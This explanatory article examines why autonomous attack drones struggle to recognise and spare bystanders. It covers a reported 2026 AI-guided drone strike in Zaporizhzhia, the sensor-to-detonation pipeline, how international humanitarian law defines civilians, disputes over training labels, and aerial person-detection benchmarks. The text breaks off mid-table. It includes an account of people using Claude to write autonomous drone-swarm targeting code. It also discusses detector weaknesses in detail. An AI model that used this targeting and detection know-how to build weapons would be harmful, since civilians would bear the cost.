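# Why it is hard to make an autonomous drone recognise and spare innocent bystanders

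## A strike in Zaporizhzhia and the steps inside an autonomous drone

An autonomous drone is an armed uncrewed aircraft that selects and attacks a target after launch without a further human decision. With most military drones, a pilot steers the aircraft by radio or fibre-optic cable, or a crew enters its destination coordinates before take-off. In the war in Ukraine, both sides already let software steer the last stretch of some flights once a pilot has picked the target. Both are now testing aircraft in which software also picks the target.

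The laws of war forbid soldiers to attack civilians who take no direct part in the fighting, or enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Here, "bystander" means any of these people, and "fighter" means anyone soldiers may lawfully attack at a given moment. A pilot ordered to spare bystanders can watch the screen and break off the attack if one appears. For an autonomous drone to follow the same order, engineers must first turn it into something software can compute, usually from a camera image, which is very difficult.

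On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later Kramer reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that software had guided the drone without a human pilot. His sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, said this would be the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had killed civilians.

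The aircraft was a Molniya, a cheap plywood drone that destroys itself in the attack and has a declared range of up to 40 km. The ordinary version needs an operator and a radio link. According to *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), the AI version carries only a camera and a computer, which handle navigation, the search for a target and the final attack run. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister had already warned on 3 July that Russian forces were using the autonomous version in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, 2026).

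### What the investigators found

Several findings suggest that the drones were autonomous, though some are stronger evidence than others. The drones had no antenna for contact with an operator. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. These two facts make a remote pilot very unlikely, but they do not show that software selected the target, because a drone flying to stored coordinates needs no antenna either.

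The computer is better evidence. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in the wreckage. These are small computers, sold for robotics and machine vision, that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the type from photographs. The module was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could open its files. They found images of terrain, which let the drone stay on course by following landmarks, and code that showed which types of object the system could recognise and attack. In *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, Katola (2026) also reported that the object-recognition code was still readable.

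The reporters photographed modules from two drones that Ukrainian officials showed them, but Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the remains of the aircraft that exploded at the petrol station. The description of the code also relies on the word of Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. It seems well established that Russia is flying drones of this kind, but less certain what software was running on this one.

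With that caution, the officials and experts reconstruct the flight as follows. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. When it got close, its software chose the exact point to strike, most likely the propane tanks, because it had been trained on such tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

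The drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there before reaching the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). On this account, the three people died because the drone flew into a wall close to them, not because its software mistook them for a propane tank. The software may never have taken their presence into account at all.

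Neither Kramer nor Meduza nor The Insider reports any check for people in the drone's software. The software may still have had one, since their articles summarise the code rather than reproduce it. But the choice of target gives little reason to expect one. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres in the city. The strike is therefore poor evidence of how well such a check would work. It is more useful as a concrete case for asking where in the drone a check would have to sit and what information it would need.

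### From camera to explosion

Military planners divide an attack into stages. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, quotes a common version: "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". The steps inside an autonomous drone are slightly different. In simplified form, six components work in sequence, and each receives mainly the output of the one before it.

| Step | What enters | What leaves |
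|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Light from the scene | A stream of images, each a grid of numbers |
| Detector | One image | A list of objects, each with a position, a label and a score |
| Tracking | The lists from successive images | Objects followed over time, with direction and speed |
| Decision | The followed objects and a description of the target | One selected target, or none |
| Flight | The selected target and the aircraft's own position and speed | Commands to the motor and control surfaces |
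| Detonation | An impact or a command | An explosion |

Real designs merge some of these steps or run them in a loop many times a second. The order still matters, because information is lost along the way. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 points contains about six million numbers. The detector reduces them to a list of perhaps a dozen lines, and the decision step works from that list. If the detector leaves a person out, the decision step receives the same list as it would if that person were not there.

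Tracking can repair some of this. A person missing from one image may appear in the next, and software that links the two can keep him on the list for a moment after he walks behind a petrol pump. An engineer has to choose how long the software keeps him there.

The last two steps normally get no information about people. Flight control receives a point to steer towards, and an impact fuse reacts to a wall in the same way as to a propane tank. In Zaporizhzhia the failure came in the flight step, after the target was selected, so checking only the area around the tanks would have meant checking the wrong place.

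### Detectors, training data and confidence scores

A detector is software that finds objects in an image and gives each a label and a score. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which are long calculations made up mostly of multiplications and additions, with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the image's pixel values and produces a list of boxes and labels, which is meaningless if the weights are random.

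The network has to be trained before it is useful. People first collect images, draw a box around each object and attach a label such as "truck". These marked images are the training data. A training program then runs an image through the network, measures how far the result differs from the marks, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the difference. It repeats this a very large number of times. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* explains that, with enough photographs of tanks, the network comes to recognise tanks. Nobody writes down a rule that a tank has tracks and a turret, and nobody can read such a rule from the trained network or fully predict what it will do with an image unlike those in the training data.

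People choose the labels, and their choice limits every later step. Kramer gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples of categories a system can learn. A network trained only on trucks and tanks cannot identify a child, and may either miss the child or classify the child as a truck.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a project that shows this choice. In mid-May 2026, a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, began using Claude to write software for a swarm of kamikaze drones. The team trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage from the internet and divided the target classes into "enemy" and "friendly". It put Russian systems on an allow-list, presumably so that the drones would not attack them. The design let the onboard model select targets, including a "person" class, and order detonation with no human involved. Anthropic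 found that the team had tested the software in simulation and on real circuit boards, reported no use in combat, and banned the accounts.

Anthropic's description mentions no class for civilians. If there was none, the system could label a civilian on camera as an enemy or a friend, or fail to detect them at all. More footage with the same two labels might help it distinguish Russian from Ukrainian equipment, but it would not add a class for civilians. The team did build in an exemption from attack, but only for its own side.

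The third item in a detector's output is the confidence score, usually a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a detector returns tank 0.91, vehicle 0.74 and person 0.32 for an image of a petrol station. Designers normally set a threshold and discard whatever scores below it. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the tank and the vehicle but discard the person. Lowering it to 0.3 would keep the person, along with many shadows and signposts that look a little like people.

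A confidence score of 0.91 means that the detector is right 91 times in 100 only if someone has tested it on images with known answers and found that rate. The score also applies to a single box, so high confidence that an object is a propane tank doesn't show whether anyone is standing next to it.

### Objective and constraint

The decision step needs a way to choose between actions. An objective is the quantity the system tries to maximise, such as the number of targets destroyed. A constraint is a condition every action must meet, whatever would be gained by breaking it.

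Let *a* be an action open to the drone, V(*a*) its military value, and H(*a*) the number of bystanders it is expected to harm. A system with only an objective picks the action with the largest V(*a*). A system that also has a constraint first removes every action for which H(*a*) is above some limit *h*, then picks the remaining action with the largest V(*a*).

Designers can also include the harm in the objective, by giving each harmed bystander a weight *w* and maximising V(*a*) − *w*H(*a*). Suppose one attack has a value of 10 and is expected to harm one bystander, while another has a value of 5 and would harm nobody. If *w* is 4, the first attack scores 6 and the second 5, so the system selects the first. If *w* is 6, the first attack scores only 4 and the system selects the second. But if the target in the first attack were worth 20, that attack would score 14 and the system would select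 it again, despite the expected harm. A constraint that limits H(*a*) to, say, 0.1 would exclude the harmful attack whatever the target's value.

Breaking off must always be an available action, because the constraint may rule out every other one. The limit on forecast harm can hardly be exactly zero, because the forecast almost never is, so somebody has to choose a number above zero.

A target profile, the stored description of what the drone is to attack, is part of the objective. The profile "Propane tank, at this petrol station" defines success for the software. It does not mention people, so it does not forbid the software to attack a tank with people around it. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article on the strike and the law, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) makes the same observation about the men who launched the Molniya: "The drone operators selected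 a target category, not a victim."

Some profiles are even looser. The same article recounts an earlier attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. Software identified the targets, but the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that everything in the selected area died, so the protection of bystanders really depended on which area was chosen.

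### What a working constraint needs

The rule "H(*a*) must stay below *h*" takes one line of code. The difficulty is computing H(*a*), which another part of the system has to do in flight from sensor data. It can do this only if five conditions hold.

1. There is a definition of a bystander in terms that software can evaluate with the data it has.
2. The system detects the people who are near enough to suffer harm, including those whom a roof or a parked car partly hides.
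3. It assigns each of them the correct status, meaning whether that person is a bystander or a fighter at that moment.
4. It forecasts who will be within reach of the blast and fragments when the drone explodes, and takes into account that the drone may explode somewhere other than planned.
5. The result has the power to stop the attack, early enough for the aircraft to turn away and without another component overriding it.

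A failure in any one of these steps can be enough to kill someone. If detection, status, forecast and stopping each worked in 95% of cases and failed independently, all four would work in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%, of cases, leaving nearly one bystander in five unprotected. Real failures are not independent, since the smoke that hides a person also makes it harder to judge what he is doing. The true figure could therefore be quite different, and testing each part separately will not reveal it.

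Kramer reports that some experts think armies should in future be required to use weapons with AI, because these can make a decision before they strike, even if an imperfect one, and an artillery shell or an unguided bomb cannot. They are right that a drone with a camera and a computer might respond to a woman running across a forecourt. Whether it does depends on all five conditions. The Zaporizhzhia drone had a camera and a computer, but no one has reported that it used either to look for people.

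Governments have not settled the separate questions of who should set the rule and whether such weapons should be legal at all. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with an agreement to hold more talks but no firm commitment to limits, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A treaty could supply a legal definition and perhaps a value for *h*, but engineers would still have to translate the definition into something a computer can check and find a way to compute H(*a*) from a moving aircraft.

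## Defining an innocent person in terms a computer can check

"Innocent" is a poor guide to whom soldiers may attack. A worker in an ammunition factory keeps his protection as a civilian although he makes the shells. A child whom a militia forces to fight may lose her protection while she is fighting, though few people would call her guilty. Melzer (2009) wrote *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. In his view, a civilian loses protection because of military necessity, not as a penalty for a crime. An engineer who receives the order "do not harm innocents" first has to replace "innocents" with a term the law defines.

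### The rule as a formula

Lawyers usually interpret the order to spare innocent bystanders as an order to follow four articles of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (ICRC, 1977), a treaty on wars between states.

- Article 48 obliges the warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and to direct their operations only against military objectives.
- Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside certain listed groups, chiefly armed forces, militias and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian.
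- Article 51 protects civilians from attack, but lifts that protection while they are taking "a direct part in hostilities". It also bars attacks that would do excessive incidental harm to them.
- Article 41 protects an enemy who is in his opponent's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to defend himself. He must commit no hostile act and must not try to escape.

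These articles combine into a short test. Let M(*x*) mean that person *x* belongs to a fighting force, D(*x*, *t*) that *x* is taking a direct part in hostilities at time *t*, and O(*x*, *t*) that *x* is out of the fight at that time. Then *x* is a fighter at time *t* if

(M(*x*) or D(*x*, *t*)) and not O(*x*, *t*)

and otherwise a bystander. The formula leaves out some special cases. Army medics and chaplains belong to the armed forces but are not combatants, and Article 42 protects people who parachute from an aircraft in distress while they are coming down. Every Casualty's *Victim status* lists other groups with rules of their own, among them relief workers, peacekeepers and journalists.

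A camera often won't provide enough information for a yes or no, so the program needs a third value, "unknown". If nobody can tell whether a person belongs to a fighting force (M), Article 50 requires the program to treat the answer as no. Melzer applies the same presumption to D. Article 50 sets no numerical threshold for doubt, so an engineer has to choose one.

The presumption is harder to apply to O. Article 41 covers someone whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. It requires a clear expression of surrender, so an enemy soldier who gives no sign of surrendering remains a lawful target. A program that treated every "unknown" as "has surrendered" would hardly ever attack a soldier, while one that treated every "unknown" as "has not surrendered" would attack a man whose raised hands are hidden behind a tree. The article also doesn't specify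 whether "should be recognized" refers to what a soldier on the spot would have noticed or to what the drone's camera could show.

### A definition by exclusion

A detector can learn to recognise trucks because trucks share visible features. Civilians are everyone in a population who is not a fighter, and they need not share any visible feature.

Clothing is only a partial substitute. Melzer points out that members of irregular forces do not become civilians by wearing no uniform or distinctive sign. Under Article 44 of the Protocol, a combatant who cannot distinguish himself from the population, as happens in some situations, keeps his status if he carries his arms openly during the fighting and while the enemy can see him moving up to an attack. A weapon is not conclusive either, because a civilian who uses necessary force against soldiers who are looting or raping keeps his protection.

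The definition also depends on the kind of war. In a war between states, according to the ICRC's *Civilian person*, civilians are people outside the armed forces who have not joined a spontaneous rising against an invader. In a civil war, they are people who belong neither to the state's forces nor to an organised armed group. Melzer counts a person as a member of such a group only if his continuous function is to take a direct part in the fighting. A man who cooks for an insurgent group is therefore normally a civilian, while a cook enlisted in a state's army is not, even though the two could look identical in photographs.

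The roboticist Noel Sharkey concluded that the law lacks an "adequate definition of a civilian that we can translate into machine code". Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, quote him but are more hopeful. They describe a real case from Afghanistan in which women and girls were cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where enemy forces had attacked before. Trabucco and Heller write that, to spare the women and girls, a soldier or a machine would have to recognise ordinary clothes, find no distinctive sign of an armed group, see that they were cutting grass and not digging positions, and tell a sickle from a rifle.

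American soldiers failed at all four, though they look like tasks for a detector. They mistook the sickles for guns, and they inferred that the women were men because the women were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one person and injured four.

The case is good evidence against the assumption that people apply the definition reliably. It is weaker evidence against Sharkey's argument, because no lawyer doubts the status of someone cutting grass. The four checks work when a person's appearance matches their legal status, and the definition causes the most trouble when it doesn't.

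### Direct participation in hostilities

D(*x*, *t*) is the hardest part of the formula. The treaties do not define direct participation, so the ICRC held five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, and then published its own reading. That reading does not bind states but is a common starting point. In Melzer's version, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets three criteria.

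**Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. Clearing the enemy's mines and wiretapping its high command both meet this criterion. Building a roadblock or cutting off the electricity does not, unless it has a military effect. The experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where troops were sheltering so that she could indicate their position to the attackers. Her status depended on how much the information mattered to the attack, which a video of her looking into the building would not show.

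The test of **direct causation** requires the act to cause the harm in one step, or to form an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. A civilian who drives ammunition to a firing position at the front is almost certainly taking a direct part in hostilities. If he drives the same load from a factory to a port, he is not, although the truck itself remains a lawful target. Planting a home-made bomb counts as direct participation, but assembling one in a workshop normally does not. Being close to the fighting is only an indication of direct participation. Software that relied on distance from the front line would wrongly include a person preparing food for troops in the middle of a battle and miss someone steering a missile from far away.

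New kinds of conduct make the causal test even harder to apply. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes a volunteer hacker who gives a group of AI agents a goal and leaves them to find and exploit weaknesses on their own. Because the agents make the decisions that lead to the harm, the "one causal step" wording makes him an indirect participant, in the same category as a weapons scientist. Saito, Godsoe and Phan consider this contrary to the rule's purpose. If lawyers with all the facts cannot agree on his status, a drone cannot determine it from an image of a man at a laptop.

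**Belligerent nexus.** The act must be designed to cause the harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another. Refugees who block a road as they flee can delay an army as much as a crowd that blocks it to help insurgents escape, but only the crowd meets this criterion.

This criterion concerns the objective purpose of an act, which Melzer separates from the state of mind of the person doing it, so the common description of it as intent is not quite right. The experts agreed almost unanimously that nobody can reliably establish a civilian's motives in a "split second" targeting decision. Under the guidance, the test is whether an observer could reasonably perceive the act as designed to help one side by harming the other. This is easier for software than reading minds, but it still has to infer purpose from context, such as who called the crowd together and which troops were on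 their way. State of mind does matter in rare cases. For example, a driver who does not know that his truck contains a remote-controlled bomb stays protected.

Melzer maintains that the three criteria together "permit a reliable distinction", which may be true for a lawyer who knows the facts. But the same guidance warns that its examples cannot replace a careful assessment of the circumstances at the time and place, and a drone lacks knowledge of those circumstances.

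### Status over time

A civilian loses protection only for the duration of each act, which includes preparing for it, travelling to the place and returning. The guidance mentions people who are farmers by day and fighters by night. Such a man may be a bystander at six o'clock, a fighter at seven when he sets out to plant a mine, and a bystander again once he is home, all in the same clothes. But a member of an armed group who has a continuous combat function remains a fighter between operations, even while asleep in the same house as the farmer.

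No amount of training can teach software to tell fighters from bystanders when nothing in its images separates them. Suppose 100 men with spades walk along a road at dusk. Five are going to bury a mine and the other 95 are coming home from the fields, but they all look alike in the images. Software that has only those images must treat all the men the same way, so it either attacks 95 bystanders along with the five fighters or spares everyone. Training it on more images of men with spades will not change this, although other evidence might, such as a record of where each man has been. The presumption of civilian status favours sparing all of them.

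### Who decides what the training data shows

Before training starts, somebody has to decide the status of every person in the images. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues that automated targeting can deliver its supposed precision only if someone has first turned potential targets into objects and sorted them into categories.

An annotator who sees a single frame can record a uniform, a weapon or a vehicle, so the network learns to recognise those objects, whatever the class is called. A lawyer with an intelligence file could assign a better label, because the file may show where a truck was going. But the image still doesn't show the destination, so the network may learn to associate the label with whatever happened to accompany it in the training data, such as one district's houses or a common make of car.

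If an annotator labels every person attacked in footage of earlier attacks as an enemy, the labels record what the attacking soldiers believed. Trabucco and Heller cite an estimate that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan. A network trained on such labels would learn the soldiers' mistakes along with their correct decisions.

Even well-informed lawyers disagree. After years of meetings, the experts the ICRC consulted were still divided on whether someone who builds improvised bombs or missiles for an armed group can be taking a direct part. They also disagreed about hostage-taking and about when voluntary human shields take a direct part. Melzer's own answer on human shields depends on the attacker's weapon, so an image of the shields isn't enough to label them correctly. Civilians who physically block infantry in a street may be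 taking a direct part, but the same people standing around the target of an air attack usually are not, because their bodies don't stop the bomb.

Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, argues from the standpoint of the US Defense Department's law of war manual that the ICRC guidance as a whole gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity, and that it recognises too narrow a range of acts as direct participation. Given the same images and facts, lawyers who share his view would label more people as fighters than lawyers who follow Melzer would. A drone trained on either set of labels would apply one side of an open legal dispute, and its output would not show which.

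A simple agreement rate can hide such disputes, because most people in most scenes are plainly civilians. Suppose two lawyers label the same 1,000 people and each marks 50 as fighters, but only 25 people are marked by both. The lawyers agree on 950 of the 1,000 people, or 95%. But they agree on only 25, or a third, of the 75 people whom one or both of them would expose to attack.

The team that builds the data set has to settle these cases somehow, and each method has a cost:

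- A majority vote produces one clean label and erases the fact that anyone objected.
- Removing the disputed images leaves a set of easy cases, so the software will do better in a test on that set than in a real village.
- Recording the share of votes keeps the disagreement, but a value of 0.6 then means that six lawyers in ten would call this person a fighter. It does not mean that the person is one with a probability of 60%.
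- Marking a person as a bystander whenever one annotator objects comes closest to the presumption in Article 50, and makes the system pass up more lawful attacks.

The last method also stretches the presumption somewhat beyond Article 50, which deals with doubt about whether a particular person is a civilian. The dispute over bomb-makers is about what the law means, and it would remain even if everyone knew exactly what the man in the workshop was doing.

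Labels also go out of date. Colijn and Podar note that a change in uniforms or legal definitions can make a trained classifier less accurate even if its software stays the same. In a long war, both sides may replace their clothing and equipment several times.

### The classes in the Serafim project

Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a drone swarm, in a project they called "DronDoc" or "Serafim". The software's three known classes were "enemy", "friendly" and "person". None was for bystanders, and Anthropic does not explain how the three fitted together.

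One drone design was intended for missions over front-line cities and corridors in Ukraine, where civilians were bound to appear on camera. A small language model on board was to choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. But the labels "enemy" and "friendly" would not have given the model a reason to observe or return to base because a person was a civilian. The label "person" does not help either, since it covers both a soldier who is firing and a woman waiting for a bus.

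The list of exempt Russian systems could protect only what someone had thought to include. It is unclear from Anthropic's summary whether the software treated everything else as open to attack. If it did, its default was the reverse of Article 50, which protects a person whose status is in doubt.

Consider what a two-way classifier does with a Ukrainian farmer. In a common design, the network computes a number for each class, higher for a closer match, and converts the numbers into shares that add up to 1. Suppose it computes −4 for "enemy" and −6 for "friendly". Both are low, because the farmer looks like neither. The share for "enemy" is nevertheless

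e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.88

because the conversion keeps only the difference between the two numbers. The decision step receives "enemy, 0.88" and has no way to learn that the match was poor. Other designs score each class separately and would return two low values. The farmer would then probably fall below the threshold and drop off the list, which does not protect him either if he is standing next to the target.

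### Three ways to draw up the classes

Label sets can be compared by the mistakes they cause. A missed bystander is someone the system overlooks or mistakes for a fighter. A false veto is a lawful attack that the system calls off because it wrongly identifies a bystander. The table shows how three designs would treat five people, assuming that the software judges by appearance.

| Person in view | Enemy or friendly | Enemy, friendly or civilian | Attack only after positive identification |
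|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldier who is firing | Enemy, correctly | Enemy, correctly | Open to attack if recognised |
| Enemy soldier with raised hands | Enemy: missed bystander | Enemy: missed bystander | Missed bystander, unless signs of surrender cancel the identification |
| Woman cutting grass | No correct label | Civilian, if the training data includes people like her | Spared, unless her sickle passes for a rifle |
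| Villager keeping lookout for an ambush | Either label, largely by chance | Civilian: false veto | Spared: false veto |
| Civilian medic with a pistol for self-defence | No correct label | Enemy, if the pistol decides it: missed bystander | Missed bystander, if a weapon is enough for identification |

If the software has only two classes, friend and enemy, it spares a civilian only when it mistakes her for a friend or overlooks her. Adding a "civilian" class lets the software label her correctly, but it brings back the problem that civilians are defined by exclusion. The network can learn only the kinds of civilian in its training data, and it may still classify a person unlike any of them as an enemy. The class is also too narrow, because the drone must spare the soldier with raised hands too.

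Attacking only what the system has positively identified as a target is closest to the law. This design needs no description of a civilian, because the weapon spares everyone it doesn't recognise as a fighter. However, it produces more false vetoes, in which the system blocks an attack on a real fighter, particularly against forces that do not wear uniforms. Trabucco and Heller support a strict form of this design, in which the weapon attacks only categories that are "without question, targetable". They concede that this might make the weapon less effective, but believe it would essentially guarantee that its attacks comply with the distinction between civilians and fighters.

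A design that lists what the system may attack and protects all else can still fail, because the software can mistake a tractor for a tank. It is also hard to name a visible category of people who are always lawful targets, since any soldier may surrender or be wounded a moment later. Tanks are a better candidate because a tank is a military objective by its nature. But the software must also look for people nearby, because a drone that recognises only tanks will attack one with a farmer standing beside it.

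## Detecting people from the air

The classes apply only to people the detector has found, however carefully engineers define them. To estimate H(*a*), the number of bystanders an attack will probably harm, the software adds up the chance of injury for each person on the detector's list. Someone missing from the list adds nothing to the sum, so the constraint allows the attack. The presumption of civilian status doesn't help either, because it applies to a person whose status is in doubt, and the software has no record of this person.

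When a detector misses a person, nothing in its output shows the miss. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested detectors for search-and-rescue drones on images that were darkened, blurred or filled with artificial smoke. The detectors drew fewer boxes around people, but most of the boxes they still drew were in the right place.

### How many pixels a person fills

The ground sample distance is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a camera pointing straight down,

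ground sample distance = height × pixel size / focal length

where the pixel size is the width of one light-sensitive point on the sensor, and a longer focal length means a more magnified image. At 300 m, with 3-micrometre pixels and a 10 mm lens, this gives 300 × 0.000003 / 0.01 = 0.09 m, or 9 cm. Seen from above, a person half a metre wide fills under six pixels across. From 100 m, a pixel covers 3 cm and the same person fills about seventeen.

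A lens with three times the focal length would give seventeen pixels from 300 m as well, but with a sensor 4,000 pixels wide, it would narrow the strip of ground in the image from 360 m to 120 m. The software would have no information about anyone outside that strip.

Many detectors shrink every image to a fixed width, commonly 640 pixels, before searching it. This reduces a frame 3,840 pixels wide to a sixth of its width, and a seventeen-pixel person to less than three pixels. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) measured the effect with YOLO11n, a small standard detector. They filmed a person in red walking over bright gravel from 117 m and counted how often the walker was among the detector's 16 highest-scoring detections. This happened 1.8% of the time when they scaled the frames to 640 pixels, and 91.7% of the time when they cut each frame into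 24 tiles at full resolution.

The result reversed at close range. From 9 m, the tiled version included the walker in its top 16 in 3.8% of samples, while a version trained on ordinary photographs did so in 88.5%. No single setting in the test worked well at both the highest and lowest heights, and an attacking drone may descend through that whole range in seconds.

### Recall and average precision

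Researchers score a detector on images in which annotators have marked every person. Recall is the share of those people that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are people.

recall = people found / (people found + people missed)

precision = people found / (people found + false alarms)

Recall, the share of people in an image that the detector finds, matters most for sparing bystanders. If an image contains ten people and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them on people, its recall is 60% and its miss rate is 40%. Its precision, the share of boxes that are on people, is 75%.

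Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold, so researchers often report average precision (AP) instead. They lower the threshold in small steps, plot precision against recall at each step, and take the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 100%. Many readers wrongly take an AP of 35% to mean that the detector finds 35% of people.

AP also depends on how closely a box must fit. The usual measure of fit is the area that the detector's box and the annotator's box share, divided by the total area they cover. In the most common version of AP, researchers average the results for ten required fits between 0.50 and 0.95. The same error in position lowers the fit more for small objects. If a box of 6 by 6 pixels is one pixel too far right and one too low, the fit is 0.53, but for a box of 60 by 60 pixels it is 0.94. A box that is a few centimetres off would still warn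 a drone that someone is there, so AP makes detectors look somewhat worse at this job than they are.

### Results on aerial benchmarks

VisDrone, the most widely used test of this kind, consists of drone images from 14 Chinese cities, with objects marked in ten classes. The share of marked objects that cover less than 32 by 32 pixels is 54% according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) and 68% according to Bellec's *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026). In *LiG-DETR*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared more than a dozen recent detectors on VisDrone. The best average precision (AP) was about 35% for pedestrians and nearly 66% for cars.

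Recall, the share of people a detector finds, is easier to relate to bystanders. Bellec started from a standard detector that found 38% of pedestrians. He raised this to 63% by doubling the width and height of the input image, adding a finer detection grid and changing the training. Other recent models do worse. The one in *Attention from Above* (2026) found 39% of pedestrians, and a very small real-time model in *End-to-End Real-Time Drone-Based Person Detection Framework Using Deep Learning* (2026) had a recall of 41%. The small model's precision was 57%, so more than four in ten of its detections were false alarms, although the article calls the detections "highly reliable".

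The VisDrone figures are mainly evidence of what a drone can establish from a distance, while it still has time to choose another action. They do not measure the chance that a drone overlooks someone beside its target, because the benchmark includes many people too far away to be endangered by an attack on an object near the drone, and a person fills more pixels as the drone approaches.

Search-and-rescue datasets come closer to the problem of detecting one person in open country. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained three detectors of different designs on HERIDAL, which contains wilderness photographs taken from high up, and SARD, which shows actors filmed from lower down. In clear daylight, the detectors found 75–79% of people in HERIDAL and 88–89% in SARD. Venkat and Anjali set a harder test on HERIDAL, with a target for false alarms and only locations absent from the training data, and the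 detector YOLO11n found 45% of people.

A detector that scores well on a benchmark may still perform poorly in the field. Venkat and Anjali describe the search for a missing hiker, Patricia Wu-Murad, in which Manzini and Murphy ran a detector over 18,759 video frames. The detector had reached 84% recall on the HERIDAL dataset, but in the search footage it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

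### Roofs, trees and crowds

People inside a building don't appear in aerial images. A thermal camera doesn't solve this, because it records the temperature of the roof. Even a perfect detector would miss a cashier inside a petrol station's shop. Any estimate of how many people are inside has to come from other information, such as the time of day.

Trees, vehicles and awnings often hide only part of a person. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in street scenes. The miss rate was on average 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden. A pedestrian behind a parked car was a typical case. Hiding part of the head raised the miss rate by only about 5 points. These figures don't apply to a camera directly overhead, because a standing person's head and shoulders cover the legs anyway. They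 are more relevant to a drone making its final approach at a shallow angle, because its view is close to that of a car.

In a crowd, people hide one another, and the software adds further errors. A detector usually produces several overlapping boxes for each object, and a clean-up step deletes all but the highest-scoring one. If two people stand close together, this step may delete one person's box as a duplicate. Other detectors return a limited number of objects per image, which Zhang and colleagues note can be too few for a dense scene. Limits on the radio link can also restrict how many detections are passed on. When Venkat and Anjali passed on only the 16 best detections in each frame, the share of people covered fell from 81% to 71%.

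How much an undercount matters depends on the rule for deciding whether to attack. If a single person near the target is enough to stop the attack, the detector needs to find only one member of a group. With a 60% chance of finding each person and independent errors, it would miss all five people in a group about once in a hundred times (0.4⁵), but a lone person 40 times in a hundred. In practice the same shadow or smoke can hide all five, which makes missing the whole group more likely. Where the law requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, an undercount makes an attack look more acceptable than it is.

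### Lying, sitting and crouching people

Most training images show people who are standing or walking. VisDrone's annotators labelled these people "pedestrian" and used "people" for anyone in another pose, such as sitting or riding. Detectors do worse on the "people" class. *Attention from Above* reports a recall of 28% for it, 11 points lower than for pedestrians, and the best average precision for the class in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues was 27.5%. Some of the difference is probably because bicycles and motorbikes hide part of the rider.

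From heights of 60 to 117 m, Venkat and Anjali also filmed a person in earth-coloured clothes keeping still while lying in the open, sitting by a tree, or half under branches. The best version of YOLO11n included this person among its top 16 detections in 0–7.5% of samples. When the person wore a bright vest, the share was as high as 100% at a height of 90 m. These were a few short clips of one person at one site, and clothing, posture, height and cover changed together, so the test can't show which of them caused the misses. The result is still worrying for the rule, because civilians under fire lie down, and so do wounded soldiers whom Article 41 protects.

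Repeated images don't necessarily help either. Ten frames of a motionless person contain almost the same pixels, so a detector that misses the person in the first frame will probably miss them in the rest. If each frame instead gave an independent 40% chance of detection, the detector would miss the person in all ten only 0.6% of the time.

### Darkness, smoke and motion blur

Vinaykumar and Kamasani set each detector's cut-off on clear images and left it unchanged, as it would be on a real mission. The table shows the range of recall across the three detectors when each disturbance was at the strongest of its three levels.

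| Condition | HERIDAL | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
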